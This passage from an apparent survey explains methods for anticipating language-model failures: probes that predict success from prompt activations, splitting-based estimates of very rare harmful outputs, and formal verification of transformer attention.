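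The size of this decline is uncertain. Each AUROC is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 questions. At high effort, the model solved 28 of these, so one of the three values averaged into the 0.64 depends on where the probe ranked two failures. On a larger set of 2,975 competition questions, the correlation between predicted and measured success rates also falls, from 0.58 to 0.40. Part of that fall may be noise, since five answers per question are too few to measure small differences in success rate well. A real decline would not be surprising, because a longer chain of reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the model has only read the question.

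The probes were still accurate enough to choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent each problem from a maths benchmark to one of five models or settings, chosen by weighing predicted success against cost. This matched the strongest one's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. Each needed its own probe, because the same activations can mean different things in different models. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code.

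A probe applied directly to the prompt gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) tries to extract more from the prompt by forecasting the activations that the answer will produce, then applying a probe trained on real answers to the forecast. The study used four sampled answers per prompt and predicted behaviours instead of correctness. On new prompts, its neural forecaster improved on a direct probe in all four groups of behaviours, although some gains were small. Both methods produce a score, and neither produces a description of the prompts that an engineer could use without running the model.

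### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Assessors and probes learn from examples of failure, and for a very rare harmful output there may be none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) therefore asks only how likely the output is. For a model M, a distribution D of prompts and a formal test C that equals 1 when the output is bad, the target is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

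In the paper's experiments, the model always picks its most probable next token, and C checks whether it is one particular token. Each prompt either produces the behaviour or doesn't, so the target is the violation rate of an exact failure set, with prompts weighted by how likely they are.

A random sample of prompts will usually produce no example of a very rare output, just as random tests miss rare failures. But rare outputs matter at scale, since an output with a probability of one in a hundred million will still occur about ten times in a billion prompts.

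*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works on probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its method splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose a score measures how close the model is to producing the bad token. A general version of the technique works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 samples and set a level that the top 10% exceed.
2. Vary these 100 samples to get 1,000 new ones that all exceed the level.
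3. Set a higher level that 10% of the new samples exceed, and repeat.

If the sixth level coincides with the bad output, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after 6,000 samples. If the samples were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to achieve the same accuracy. The real error is larger because each batch is generated from the previous one.

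Methods that model the activations add another error. Many start by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that they are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For instance, two neurons might take extreme values on the same prompts. According to *Estimating Rare Events*, the resulting distortion mainly leads to overestimates of the probability of rare events. These estimates are also hard to judge. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ is off by less than one in a million but is a hundred times too high, so the paper proposes new scoring rules for very small probabilities.

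Such an estimate is a single number for one model, one distribution of prompts and one output, and changing any of them requires a new calculation. It does not identify what condition separates the dangerous prompts from the rest, although a method that varies actual prompts would produce failing examples to study. The behaviour is also far simpler than the ones that worry developers, because a formal test can recognise a token but no such test exists for "gives dangerous medical advice". One of the models in the 2026 paper also has only a single layer.

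### What verifiers can prove about transformers

A proof would cover even the rarest prompt in a region, but language models are transformers, and the possible outputs of their attention layers are hard to enclose in simple shapes. Attention layers multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas in a fully connected layer one factor is a fixed weight.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, attribute frequent false alarms in earlier verifiers to loose bounds on these products. They express a tighter, nonlinear bound with ReLUs, so existing ReLU relaxations apply. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0 and at least a + b − 1. Taking the larger of these two bounds gives relu(a + b − 1), a tighter bound than either alone.

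The winner of the 2026 verification competition left many problems about vision transformers unsolved, although the models had at most 76,000 parameters and the problems concerned only small changes to an image. A language model with 7 billion parameters is roughly 100,000 times larger. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) cites earlier proofs that a text classifier is robust to word substitutions. If each of ten words has five permitted substitutes, such a proof covers about 60 million texts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

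Some verifiers replace the discrete words with a continuous region around the vectors that represent them. A proof for the whole region holds for every text whose vectors lie inside it, but a counterexample may be a vector that matches no word.

Proving something about a generated answer is even harder than proving it about a single predicted class. Each new token becomes part of the next input, so a proof about a 100-token answer has to cover every sequence the model might produce. It also needs a postcondition for the finished text, which could forbid a certain string but, as with the X-ray classifier, could not express "the answer is correct".
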